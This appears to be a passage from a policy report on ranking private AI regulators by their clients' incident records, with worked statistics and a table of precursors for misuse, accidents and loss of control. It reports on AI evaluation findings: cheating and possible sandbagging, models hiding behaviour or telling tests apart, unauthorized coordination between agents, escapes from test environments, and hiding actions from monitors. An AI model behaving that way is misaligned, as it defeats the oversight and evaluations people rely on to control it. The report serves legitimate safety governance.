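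METR checked whether OpenAI's GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming when it evaluated the model. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's written reasoning helped show that this was unlikely, and also found many instances of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident in the results. The method depends on readable reasoning and honest answers from the developer, and METR expected it to need considerable work as models improved.

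Concealment biases any count of attempts downwards, as Bouke notes, because some never enter the records. A government could compare the rate of recorded attempts in tests with the rate in a random sample of ordinary use. A much lower rate in tests on similar tasks would suggest that the model can distinguish tests from ordinary use. Similar rates would be only mildly reassuring, since an agent might conceal its behavior in both settings.

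### Ranking regulators without knowing the absolute risk

A government choosing between regulators arguably doesn't need to know the chance of catastrophe, only whose clients are safer. If every weight is 100 times too high, so is every regulator's score, and their order stays the same. Ayoub and colleagues built their nuclear models partly to make such comparisons. Plants' own risk models differ too much to compare, so the team assesses every plant with the same "ruler", even though it gives only a rough estimate for each.

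Plain counts can also show real differences. Suppose one regulator's clients have 40 incidents and another's have 20, with equal exposure and equal detection. If the underlying rates were the same, each of the 60 incidents would be equally likely to come from either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 1.1 to 3.6, so the first regulator's clients very probably have the higher rate.

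That conclusion is weaker if the incidents are not independent. If every four incidents share a cause, the comparison is between ten causes and five, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time. Counting causes instead of incidents, as Gomez and colleagues propose, prevents this mistake.

Equal exposure is also hard to achieve. Bouke calculates from OpenAI's figures that the July agents coordinated without authorization about 47 times as often per task on tasks that no model had ever solved as on other tasks. A regulator that required more of these unsolved tasks would have recorded far more incidents with the same agents.

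Unequal detection can reverse the ranking of two regulators by incident count. If one finds 80% of its clients' incidents and records 40, while the other finds 25% and records 20, the real totals are about 50 and 80.

Ranking regulators by the severity of their clients' incidents fails when the clients have different kinds of incident. If one regulator's clients had 20 escapes from test environments and another's had five cases in which a model gave dangerous biological advice, the first regulator has the worse record only if an escape is more than a quarter as dangerous as a case of bad advice. When the severity weights are uncertain by a factor of a hundred, nobody can tell which record is worse. Error in the weights cancels out of the comparison only when both regulators' incidents had the same barriers left to pass before causing severe harm.

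Even a correct ranking of regulators doesn't show that the best one is good enough, or that it made its clients safer. Showing that it made them safer requires the comparisons used to solve the attribution problem. A government deciding whether to allow a model at all still needs some estimate of the absolute risk.

### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

The problem of mixed incidents is worst across three broad types of harm. In misuse, a person deliberately uses AI to do damage. In an accident, a system does damage that neither a person nor the system was aiming for. In loss of control, an AI agent pursues something its operators did not authorize, and they cannot easily stop it.

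| Type | Useful precursor | A barrier it says little about |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A model gives working advice on a dangerous pathogen | Whether the person can obtain materials and a laboratory |
| Accident | An agent deletes a company's files by mistake | Whether the same error could reach a hospital or power plant |
| Loss of control | An agent hides unauthorized actions from a monitor | Whether it could survive a determined effort to shut it down |

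Oil companies learned that a fall in slips and trips is weak evidence of a lower risk of explosions unless the two share a cause. Similarly, a regulator might prevent nearly every accidental deletion without making a model any less likely to help a terrorist. The July attack provided a good deal of evidence about unauthorized cooperation between agents, but almost none about how well OpenAI's public products refuse questions about pathogens.

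The types overlap in places. An agent that can break into a company without permission could do the same for a criminal who asked it to. If an agent copied a model's weights to the open internet, that failure of control would also enable misuse, because anyone could then remove the safeguards.

The link between a precursor and severe harm can also change. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* divides the making of a biological weapon into informational and physical stages. Today, AI mainly helps with the informational ones. Automated laboratories and DNA synthesis may let it help with the physical stages too, and dangerous advice that was a minor precursor would then become a serious one.

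A government would therefore do better to score each type separately and require a private regulator to pass all three. A single combined score would let a regulator offset poor work on biological misuse by preventing many file deletions.
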